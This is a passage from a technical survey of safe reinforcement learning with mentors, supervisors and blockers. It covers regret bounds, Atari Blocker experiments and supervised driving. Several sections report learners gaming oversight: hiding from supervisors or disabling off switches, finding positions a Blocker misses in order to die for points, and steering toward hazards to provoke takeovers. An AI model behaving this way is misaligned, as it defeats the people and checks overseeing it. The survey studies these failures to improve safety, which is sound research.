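A is the number of actions, and τ is roughly the reward lost to a repairable mistake, measured in steps' worth of reward. The term ηN accounts for the learner discarding the true hypothesis, and τ/m accounts for repairable mistakes it makes when it changes plans between intervals. The square-root term covers reward lost while the learner follows wrong hypotheses, and the last term covers intervals in which it delegates.

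A lower cut-off makes the learner safer but slower to learn. Longer intervals make it change plans less often but spend more time on a wrong plan. Kosoy balances these effects by making η shrink as H^(−1/4) and m grow as H^(1/4). All four terms then shrink as H^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4). When H rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, regret per step falls by a factor of about 3.2 and the number of delegations rises by the same factor. The share of steps on which the learner delegates therefore falls by a factor of about 32.

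The rates are good, but the other factors can be enormous. For any particular true hypothesis, the bound grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 10 hypotheses, 2 actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, the bound falls below 10% of the maximum reward only when H exceeds about 550 billion steps, even if the unstated constant is 1. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions about the world would produce about a million hypotheses, making N^(3/2) about a billion.

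The designers must also choose η and m for a particular H, so the algorithm is not "anytime", meaning that they have to decide in advance how far ahead it should look. A learner tuned for H = 10,000 uses a cut-off about three times as high as one tuned for 1,000,000. If the first learner runs for a million steps, it still takes the larger risk near the start, when entering a trap would lose it nearly a million steps of reward instead of 10,000.

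The theorem in the 2017 post holds in environments with traps because the advisor never enters them. Michael Cohen, who designed BoMAI and Mentee, commented on the post that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, because one of the proofs sets aside all states that the learner cannot reach from its starting state. That step does not remove the traps that the learner can reach. In the two-door hall, for example, the learner can reach both rooms from the hall but cannot return from either.

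### Trial runs on request

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that specifies a policy, requests a roll-out (a trial run of that policy), and learns from the result, rather than asking what a mentor would do. Over T steps, a quantity they call active regret grows no faster than √T, and the learner requests on the order of log T steps of trial runs. Raising T from 10,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5. In small grid worlds, this learner did better than R-max and UCRL.

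Whoever provides the trial runs doesn't need to know what is dangerous, but someone or something has to carry them out. Without a good simulator, trying out a dangerous policy causes the accident during the trial instead of when the learner acts.

Plaut and colleagues point out that these bounds also depend on γ*, a rough measure of how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the amount of help grow in proportion to T, so the bounds guarantee nothing useful.

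### Catastrophe as a product of survival chances

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, first set reward aside and asked only whether the learner survives. Their *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. At each step t, the learner observes an input xₜ and takes an action yₜ or queries the mentor. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The probability of surviving all T steps is the product

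μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's, with both facing the same inputs.

The usual "no-regret" standard, which requires only that average regret per step shrink to zero as the number of steps T grows, is far too weak here. Suppose a learner designed to run for T steps has a 1/√T risk of a fatal error at each step. Its average risk per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. But when T is 10,000, the risk is 1% per step, and the chance of surviving every step is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The chance is even lower for larger T. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to shrink to zero as T grows.

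The learner never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's actions. This reflects the fact that in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Because the learner's behaviour does not depend on what the dangers are, a single guarantee covers every set of dangers that meets the assumptions.

### When a safe mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any learner whose query rate shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

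In the construction, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The construction divides the range from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one action has no risk and the other has a small risk, which is highest in the middle and zero at the edges. The safe action varies from section to section with no pattern, so asking for help in one section doesn't reveal which action is safe in the others.

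With a million steps, 1,000 queries and 31,623 sections, the learner can ask in at most about 3% of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it chooses the riskier action about 484,000 times. If the risk in the middle of a section is about 1 in 63,000, the average risk of a wrong choice is about 1 in 126,000. The learner then has only about a 2% chance of surviving, while the mentor always survives. With 100 million steps, 10,000 queries and a million sections, the learner's chance falls to about 4 in a million. The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of steps, because with too few sections the learner could ask about them all, and with too many the mistakes would be too small to matter.

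No single choice here is very dangerous, and similar inputs carry similar risks. The learner fails because the mentor's policy is too complicated to learn from a few examples.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of sufficiently simple policies. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", with one rule for every distance c, has a VC dimension of 1. For an obstacle at 20 metres, some values of c make the car brake and others don't, but no value makes it brake for an obstacle at 30 metres and not for one at 20.

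Inputs must also not be too concentrated. For instance, if σ = 0.1, a region that makes up 1% of the space can receive at most 10% of the inputs on average. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class must instead have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that such an adversary can force even the best predictor to make. This condition is stricter, and some very simple classes fail it, including thresholds such as the braking rules.

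The other main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is also nearly as safe in a similar one. For inputs x and x′, with π_m as the mentor's policy,

|μₜ(x, π_m(x)) − μₜ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The right-hand side is the distance between the inputs multiplied by a constant L. If L is 2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from x′ adds at most 0.02 to the risk at x. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail unless the inputs representing the two X-rays were far apart. Without local generalization, even a simple class of policies is not enough, because a single mistake could be fatal.

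The algorithm combines a standard method called Hedge with a check of how familiar the situation is. Hedge gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. The learner queries the mentor at random times to keep these weights up to date. Before taking the action Hedge proposes, the learner checks whether the mentor chose that action at an earlier input within a distance r of the current one, counting only inputs where this check made it ask. If there is no such input, it asks the mentor.

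For example, suppose the mentor turned left at input 0.50 and right at 0.80, and r is 0.05. At 0.52, the learner turns left without asking if Hedge proposes left, but asks the mentor if Hedge proposes right. The learner also never tries an action that it hasn't seen the mentor take. It can still make mistakes, because the mentor might have turned right at 0.52. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the extra risk from each mistake to L · r.

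If n numbers describe each input, total regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). When n = 1, these rates are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6).

### Adding reward

*Avoiding Catastrophe* leaves open whether a learner in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets can also earn high reward while asking for help less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell showed that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026). Their result also allows infinitely many states, so the learner may never see the same state twice.

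They replace Hedge with any method that learns to predict the mentor well, and keep the familiarity check. A simple example shows how the bounds work when r = T^(−1/(n+1)). It assumes that one number describes each state, states are at most 1 apart, and there are two actions. It also sets the VC dimension, σ, L and all unstated constants to 1.

| | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 1,000 | 31,623 |
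| Limit on mistakes | 79 | 359 |
| Distance r at which the learner asks | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Limit on queries in unfamiliar states | 279 | 2,359 |
| Limit on the share of steps with a query | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Limit on total extra risk | 0.79 | 0.36 |

The limit on the number of mistakes rises, but the limit on the harm from each mistake falls faster, so the total risk declines. The decline is slow, and a total extra risk of 0.36 would still be unacceptable for a surgical robot.

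Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to reward by showing that any learner that avoids catastrophe well enough in every environment that meets the assumptions must also earn nearly as much as the mentor. The proof compares a mentor and a learner that start separately from the same state. They stay in matching states as long as the learner's actions lead where the mentor's would. Each mistake has at most an L · r chance of separating them, again by local generalization. Once separated, the learner may lose up to one unit of reward at every remaining step, so the regret from ending up in worse states is at most T times the total chance of separation. Including the reward lost directly through worse actions, the regret is at most T + 1 times the total extra risk.

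If the total extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/4), regret grows as T^(3/4), which is slower than T, so the algorithm is no-regret. The mentor and the learner each follow their own path, so the comparison counts the full loss from entering a trap.

The learner never uses the rewards it receives and aims only to match the mentor. Kosoy's learner can outperform its advisor because it knows the rewards, but it needs an advisor that never enters a trap.

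This algorithm must also be given T in advance. Plaut and colleagues say a standard "doubling trick" removes this requirement. The learner plans for a short period, then restarts with a period twice as long each time one ends. This works well for average regret, but it seems harder to apply to the total risk of catastrophe, because each short early period carries its own risk and more careful behaviour later cannot undo a catastrophe.

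### The cost of many dimensions

The learner can act alone only near places where it has seen the mentor act, so it needs examples throughout the space. If states lie on a line of length 1 and examples must be 0.1 apart, it needs about 10. For a square it needs about 100, and for a ten-dimensional cube about 10 billion.

In the 2026 bound, the share of steps with a query shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. This table shows only that factor. The full bound multiplies it by others, including the nth power of the largest distance between any two states the learner encounters.

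| Dimensions | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | Steps needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 22% | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 96% | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

With 100 dimensions, which is very few for a robot with a camera, the bound would allow the learner to ask at nearly every step of any realistic lifetime. A real learner might ask much less, because the bound is only an upper limit and real situations may occupy a small part of the space. Asking for help does not cause the problem by itself. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for learners that can recover from every mistake. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with existing recorded data, so that the mentor's answers do not have to cover the whole space.

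They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a list of policies that approximates the whole class, and producing that list takes a great deal of computation. The learner must also observe the full state and measure exactly how far it is from earlier states, but reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem. If the detector missed 1% of 500 unfamiliar steps, the learner would act without protection about five times, and the proof does not limit the damage on those steps.

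### The results compared

In this table, H is Kosoy's effective horizon, T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. The growth rates leave out constants, logarithms and other factors.

| Result | Environment | What the mentor must be | Regret measured against | Growth of regret | Growth of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2019 | MDP with traps, finitely many states and hypotheses | Never enters a trap, and takes an optimal action with probability above ε | The optimal policy | H^(3/4) | H^(1/4) |
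| Maillard and colleagues, 2019 | Large class of MDPs with traps, finitely many states | Able to provide trial runs of the learner's policy | A measure called active regret | √T | log T steps of trial runs |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Any sequence of inputs that meets the assumptions | A fixed, learnable policy with local generalization | The mentor's chance of survival on the same inputs | Shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
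| Plaut and colleagues, 2026 | MDP with traps, possibly infinitely many states | A fixed, learnable policy with local generalization | The mentor's reward on its own path | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The low query counts in the two 2019 results do not make those methods more efficient in general. Both assume finitely many states, so given enough time the learner could ask about every state. Kosoy's learner also has to calculate probabilities for a complete list of hypotheses, which in a complex world raises the same kind of computing problem as Cohen and Hutter's learner.

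### A mentor who does not understand the plan

Kosoy's theorem requires the advisor to avoid traps in every state, including states that only the learner would bring about. A reader asked her why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. For example, an AI system partway through building a nuclear reactor might hand the next decision to someone who doesn't know how reactors work. That person couldn't tell which steps would be catastrophic, and might have to understand much of the system's model of the world to find out.

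Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. An advisor may act sensibly when working alone but not when taking over from an AI system halfway through, because the reasons for the earlier steps are hidden inside the system. She proposed that the advisor keep a "diary" explaining its reasoning as fully as possible. The diary would be part of the environment, and the learner would assume that writing in it has no side effects on anything else. Since the learner takes only actions that the advisor might have taken, it would have to keep the diary too. For the same reason, it would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how the reactor works, because an advisor would not do so.

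The reader replied that this amounts to requiring the AI system to be transparent. Kosoy answered that the designers would not need a separate method to add transparency, because it would follow from the learner's ordinary rule for delegating. She hoped to analyze the idea formally. As it stands, it depends on the advisor being able to spot a flawed explanation. If a convincing but mistaken entry persuades the advisor to take a fatal step, the advisor is no longer ε-sane and the theorem no longer applies.

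A weaker version of Kosoy's requirement also allows for states in which the advisor becomes unreliable, but in 2017 she had already called even this version unrealistic for humans. She added that it made the theory unsuitable for studying how AI could prevent catastrophes, since it assumes that the advisor can already avoid them all. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), she also developed a variant in which the learner can deal with catastrophes that its advisor could not handle alone, but left it out of the 2019 paper.

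The objection is weaker against the learner in the 2026 paper, which tries to do what its mentor would do. A mentor who doesn't understand reactors would not start building one, so the learner would rarely be halfway through building one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter make a similar point in favour of Mentee. But a learner that stays within what its mentor understands gives up the plans that only a more capable system could devise.

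## What happens when a human watches and overrides the learner?

With a supervisor, the learner does not have to judge when to ask for help. Each step runs as follows:

1. The learner observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The supervisor accepts the action or replaces it with a safer one.
3. The environment receives the final action and produces the next state and a reward.
4. The learner trains on a record of the step, which may include a penalty for the override.

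### What goes into the record

Suppose a car is near the right edge of a road. The learner proposes steering right, but the supervisor steers left. The car stays on the road and earns a reward of 1. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that prevent unsafe actions, lists four ways to record such a step. In this example, the penalty for an override is 10.

| What the learner stores | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
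|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | Right | 1 |
| The proposed action with a penalty | Right | −9 |
| The executed action | Left | 1 |
| Both, as two records | Right, and left | −9 for right, 1 for left |

Storing the proposed action without a penalty teaches the learner that steering right near the edge is safe, which is true only while the supervisor is watching.

Storing the executed action accurately records what steering left does. This suits methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that another agent chose. But the data contain no example of steering right, so the learner may overrate it, as offline learners do with untried actions.

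Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyzed how overrides affect what different algorithms learn. Q-learning's update uses the best next action, even if a supervisor would block it. Langlois and Everitt prove that the policy that solves Q-learning's equations is optimal for the environment without a supervisor, so the learner has no incentive to get around the overrides. To find that policy, however, the learner would need experience of every action, including those the supervisor always blocks.

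Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that earn the most reward, adapt to overrides. Such a learner may benefit from hiding from its supervisor, disabling an off switch, or making its policy look harmless. Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. Damage to a robot's motors is mathematically the same as an override, so a robot that ignores overrides would also ignore damage that it ought to notice and avoid.

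Penalizing the learner for an override teaches it that the blocked action was bad without anyone carrying it out. The penalty also discourages the learner from exploiting a skilled supervisor. Suppose a clumsy learner earns 6 points per trip by driving itself, while the supervisor would earn 10. Without a penalty, the learner gains 4 points by steering at a ditch if that makes the supervisor take over for the rest of the trip. With a 5-point penalty for the override, it would end up with only 5 points, so it does better by driving itself.

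### A scheme that works with any learner

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a general way to let a human intervene in a learner's training. A "protocol program" between the learner and the environment lets the human change the learner's actions and the states and rewards the learner observes. The human doesn't need to know how the learner works, so developers can replace the learning algorithm without redesigning the supervision.

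In Abel and colleagues' example, a learner crosses a grid that contains pits of lava. It gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 200 for falling into lava. When the learner tries to step into a pit, the human sends no action to the environment. The learner stays in the same cell and receives a reward of −200 or less, with no sign that a human intervened. In a small environment, the program can store every blocked action in a table, and the human can leave once the learner has attempted each catastrophic action. For larger environments, they proposed training a classifier to recognise catastrophic actions.

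The human's judgement does not have to be perfect. Suppose the human's estimate of each action's value is never wrong by more than β, and the human blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest. If β = 5 and the best action is worth 100, the human may estimate it as low as 95 but cannot estimate any other action above 105. The difference is at most 10, so the human never blocks the best action. The highest estimate is at least 95, so the human allows only actions estimated at 85 or more, which are worth at least 80. A single mistake therefore loses at most 20 in value, or 4β.

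Abel and colleagues state this limit for the learner's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time. A learner that made a mistake of this size at every step could lose many times as much.

They tried the scheme on Catcher, a simple game similar to Pong, and treated exceeding a speed limit as a catastrophe. A program did the blocking instead of a human. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected learner played nearly as well as a protected one, but its total reward over the whole period was about five times worse.

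### Four and a half hours of Atari

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used real human supervisors. They wanted a learner to master a task without a single catastrophe, defined as any action the supervisor considers unacceptable even at the start of training. Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so they chose one outcome in each of three games to count as a catastrophe.

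| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the learned blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | Another choice by the learner | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

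The supervisor could prevent all of these at the last moment, without any skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. The learner received a penalty for each one. The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. The Blocker scored each proposed action and blocked it if the score was above a threshold. To avoid missing a catastrophe, the researchers could start with a threshold so low that the Blocker stopped many harmless actions, then raise it until the learner could learn. The Blocker supervised the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

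Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. A second comparison learner received penalties but was not blocked after the initial human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. This learner caused far fewer catastrophes than the one without oversight, but it never stopped causing them, and it scored lower than the learner with a Blocker.

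In Pong, the learner with the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes, long after it had mastered the game, because it forgot how bad catastrophic actions were. Making its choices less random did not help, but the attempts became rarer when the researchers switched off learning. While the network was still learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A learner that stops making a mistake no longer gets reminders of how bad the mistake is, so the supervision has to continue even when the learner seems safe.

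The Pong Blocker also worked with learners it had not supervised before. It stopped every attempt even by a learner that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the learner could gain points by dying. If the character dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where an unskilled player earns more points than on Level 2. The penalty could not remove this incentive because the learner received it only when the Blocker detected the danger.

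An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. The learner then found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the average rate from 2,000 deaths per million frames to about 100, compared with 5,000 without oversight.

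Penalties caused a different problem in Space Invaders. After the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the learner stayed to the left of that barrier, where it could fire without a penalty. It rarely went near the other two barriers, so the human had little chance to show the Blocker what to do there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen. Placing a physical robot in every dangerous situation may be harder.

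The method also needs an environment slow enough for a person to react. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the method would take too much human labour in more complex games.

### Using a model to shorten the human phase

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce this labour in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. Their learner first trains a model to predict the next state and reward, then plans by comparing random action sequences in the model, much as the ReQueST agent did. After 200 episodes, an ordinary learning algorithm takes the learner's successful runs as its starting point. A human blocks dangerous actions for at most 1,000 steps near the start, and a learned blocker then takes over.

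The experiments used two small grids, one with fire and the other an island surrounded by water. The table shows how often each learner entered the fire or water during training.

| Learner | Fire grid | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary with a blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based start | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based start with a blocker | 7 | 22 |

The model also produced better training data for the blocker. After 1,000 steps of human supervision on the island, the blocker was correct on 89% of test actions, compared with 78% for a blocker trained on the ordinary learner's data. After 2,000 steps, the figures were 100% and 86%.

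The improvement came from fewer false alarms. Prakash and colleagues claim that their blocker also caught more of the dangerous actions on average, but they report 98% for their blocker and 98.5% for the other blocker. After 1,000 steps, their blocker caught every dangerous action in the test, but the learner it supervised still entered the water 22 times. A blocker that passes a test on past actions can still fail when the learner starts to behave differently.

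### Learning to drive under supervision

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a trained program, called the expert, to supervise a learner in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The expert completed 86% of test trips by itself. During the learner's training, it took over whenever its own probability of choosing the learner's proposed action was below a threshold η.

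Training lasted about 200,000 steps, equivalent to 11 hours of driving, with almost no collisions. The learner then drove unsupervised on new roads, where it completed 85% of trips and had 0.56 collisions per trip, compared with the expert's 1.26. But the expert had also learned by trial and error in the simulator, and the learner's collision count excludes the expert's earlier accidents.

Peng and colleagues prove that the total risk during training, with later steps counting for less, is at most

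ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

Here ε is the highest probability that the expert makes an unsafe move at any step, γ is the discount factor, and K is the size of the largest set of actions that the expert would accept. When the expert drives alone, the risk is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the expression in brackets is 120, so the bound for the supervised learner is 120 times as high. In the experiments, less capable experts, which completed only 60% or 30% of trips, allowed more collisions during training.

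*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) replaced the expert with a person at a steering wheel and pedals. Its method, HACO, uses no reward from the environment. It stores the learner's proposed action and the human's action, then raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers that of the learner's. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the human was in control for about 8,300 of those steps.

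The learner also receives a penalty at the first step of each takeover. The penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between the learner's action and the human's, treated as vectors, so it is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. Li and colleagues chose this measure because people react late, and the learner may already be correcting its mistake when the human takes over. When they used a fixed penalty of 1 instead, the learner avoided takeovers by not moving.

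Removing the penalty for takeovers entirely was just as bad. The learner drove straight for the edge of the road to make the human take over, and it completed none of its test trips when unsupervised. Peng and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they removed the limit on takeovers from their method. Penalties are still used, for example in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which also makes the learner revisit takeovers more often than ordinary steps.

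### Harm during training and the finished driver

Li and colleagues counted safety violations (collisions with vehicles or obstacles) separately for training and testing. Their comparison includes HG-DAgger and IWR, which mainly imitate human drivers' corrections, and an offline learner trained on an hour of human driving.

| Method | Steps of training data | Violations in training | Test trips completed | Violations per test trip |
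|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalties, no supervisor | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| Conservative Q-learning, offline | 36,000 | None by the learner | 11% | 6.82 |

HACO and the unsupervised learner ended up driving about equally well, but the unsupervised learner had about 92 times as many collisions during training. The offline learner did no harm while training but afterward crashed more often than any other method in the table, so safe training does not ensure a safe driver.

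In a small trial by Peng and colleagues, with a person supervising on a single map, supervision similarly prevented many collisions during training but produced a slightly worse driver. The supervised learner had about 6 collisions in training and then completed 90% of test trips. The unsupervised learner had about 453 and then completed 94%, with half as many collisions per test trip as the supervised one.

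Most of the reduction in violations came from shorter training. HACO had about 1 violation per 1,000 steps and the unsupervised learner about 2.8, but HACO needed one thirty-third as many steps. In the single-map trial, the rate was about 6 times lower and training about 12 times shorter. These averages may understate how much the supervisor prevented directly, since an unsupervised learner probably crashes most often at the start.

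Even with a person at the wheel, the HACO learner had 30 collisions, which would be unacceptable on a real road. The evidence is also limited, because only one person supervised each run, and Li and colleagues repeated the main experiment only three times and ran some comparisons once. People usually intervened by slowing the car down, and the learner picked up their caution, so after training it drove slowly and often gave way at junctions.

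### Late and imperfect corrections

More recent work examines the quality of human corrections more closely. If a driver takes over halfway through a six-second recording, the first three seconds show the car heading into trouble and the last three show the driver getting it out. A learner that imitates the whole recording learns to get into trouble before getting out of it. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), which uses takeovers from real driving, creates extra versions of each recording in which the correction begins earlier, in half-second steps. It also generates alternatives for cases where the human did not need to take over.

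Taking over earlier may still not prevent a collision. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) tested whether a highly capable expert program's plans would have prevented collisions if it had taken over beforehand. In about 30% of the situations examined, its plan still led towards a collision. Some takeovers came too late, the program considered too few possible manoeuvres, and it relied on information the learner could not see. Taking over very early also has a drawback, because the learner then rarely experiences the situations its own mistakes create.

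Other projects collect or reuse takeovers without putting anyone at risk. *TakeAD* (2025) replaces the human driver with a rule-based program that takes control for two seconds when it predicts a collision. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reconstructs the situations in which an expert took over and lets the driving model learn in them by trial and error. How well this prepares the model depends on how accurate the reconstructions are.

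Human corrections of robots are also unreliable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by a reference estimate of how well each action served the task. A cautious correction could score badly by this measure and still prevent damage, but the result undermines methods like HACO that always treat the human's action as better. *Q-OIL* instead uses corrections as loose guidance.

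*ROVE* (2026) likewise assumes that corrections vary in quality when people control humanoid robots remotely. It cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the hand jump and the robot perform worse afterwards.

HIL-SERL, a widely cited method for training physical robots, saves human corrections both with its demonstrations and with the robot's ordinary experience, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). A run that succeeds after a human rescues the robot also contains the robot's mistakes from before the rescue. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that current methods assign credit wrongly because they treat all these steps alike. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) adds that copying everything in such a mixed record keeps pulling the policy back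 towards old behaviour, even after the robot has improved. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as reference signals that directly shape each policy update, rather than as examples to copy.

Liu et al. (2026) note in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that constant watching also tires people and slows their reactions. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a second system to detect when a physical robot had stopped making progress and to guide it back. Compared with leading methods that use human supervisors, it needed 57% fewer human interventions and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. Neither figure measures accidents during training, and *UniIntervene++* keeps a human ready to take over for safety.

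## Can a trained program take the human's place?

A program can watch a learner at full speed without getting tired. The Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained on a human's decisions watched its learner for most of the learner's training. Other programs protect a learner without copying a person's judgement. Designers can instead write the rescue rules by hand, train the program where accidents do no harm, reuse a policy that already works fairly well, or teach the program from recordings of accidents.

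### An instructor that cannot do the task

A parent who can't ride a bicycle can still help a child learn to ride one, by fitting training wheels or by running alongside ready to catch the child. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues built an automatic instructor on this idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020).

The instructor has a fixed list of interventions. Each consists of a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the learner when it enters one. The learner stays safe during training if the trigger states include every unsafe state and no single action can take it from a non-trigger state to an unsafe one. On a grid with lakes, for example, designers can make every cell next to a lake a trigger state. A move covers only one cell, so the learner must enter one of these cells before it can reach the water, and the instructor then moves it away. This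 works whatever the learner tries, but the designers have to know where the danger is and how far one action can move the learner.

The instructor will eventually leave, so it also limits how often the learner may need rescuing. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.1 rescues per episode, and the instructor never misses a danger. Without the instructor, the learner can fail only by passing through a state where it would have been rescued. It will therefore fail at most once in ten episodes on average, which may be acceptable in a game but not in a car.

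The choice of intervention affects how quickly the learner improves. The instructor follows a teaching plan, which is a short sequence of interventions. It moves on to the next intervention when the learner's average reward is high enough and the learner needs rescuing only rarely. The instructor tries a plan on one learner, records how well that learner finally performs, and tries an improved plan on a new learner.

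The first test used a version of the game Frozen Lake, in which the learner crosses a 10 by 10 grid and slips sideways on 20% of its moves. A soft reset puts the learner back where it was one step earlier, while a hard reset sends it to the start. The instructor found its plan after working with 30 learners.

| Training | Average failures in training | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No instructor | 3,076 | 77% |
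| Soft resets next to a lake | 0 | 85% |
| Soft resets within two cells of a lake | 0 | 83% |
| Hard resets | 0 | 0% |
| The instructor's plan | 0 | 96% |

Learners with only hard resets went back to the start so often that they never found the goal. Soft resets let learners recover from mistakes that would later be fatal, so their progress stalled. The instructor started with soft resets and then switched to hard ones.

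In the second test, Lunar Lander, the learner had to land a simulated spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground that it could not sense. Learners with the instructor failed an average of 1.6 times in 1.5 million training steps, while learners on their own failed 1,229 times. But after training, the supervised learners failed on 10.5% of their landings and the others on 7.9%. The same plan worked about as well for learners with noisy sensors or a simpler network.

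The simulator makes these rescues easy. When the lander enters a trigger state, the instructor moves it to a safe position and sets its speed to zero. A real spacecraft would need a very capable controller to do this. Turchetta and colleagues point out that aircraft already have reliable systems to prevent stalls and collisions. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) notes that Turchetta and colleagues' version of the safety problem is less general than the standard one, and that they have to train the instructor beforehand.

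### A guide trained where accidents do no harm

Designers can let a program learn to be careful in a laboratory or simulator instead of writing rescue rules. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) trained such a program, called a guide, without telling it what the later task would be. They rewarded the guide for moving as far as possible at each step, subject to a limit on unsafe actions, so it learned to roam widely while keeping away from danger. The guide then helped a separate learner in the real task.

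Yang and colleagues tried two ways to share control. In one, the guide takes most of the early actions and its share falls steadily. In the other, the learner begins every episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe step and keeps control until the episode ends.

The takeover rule gives the guide control only after something has gone wrong. This fits Yang and colleagues' definition of safety, which limits the average cost of unsafe steps per episode and allows a few such steps. The rule would not help in the two-door hall, where the learner would already be stuck in the bad room when the guide took control.

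The learner also receives a bonus for acting as the guide would:

r + β · log π_g(a | s)

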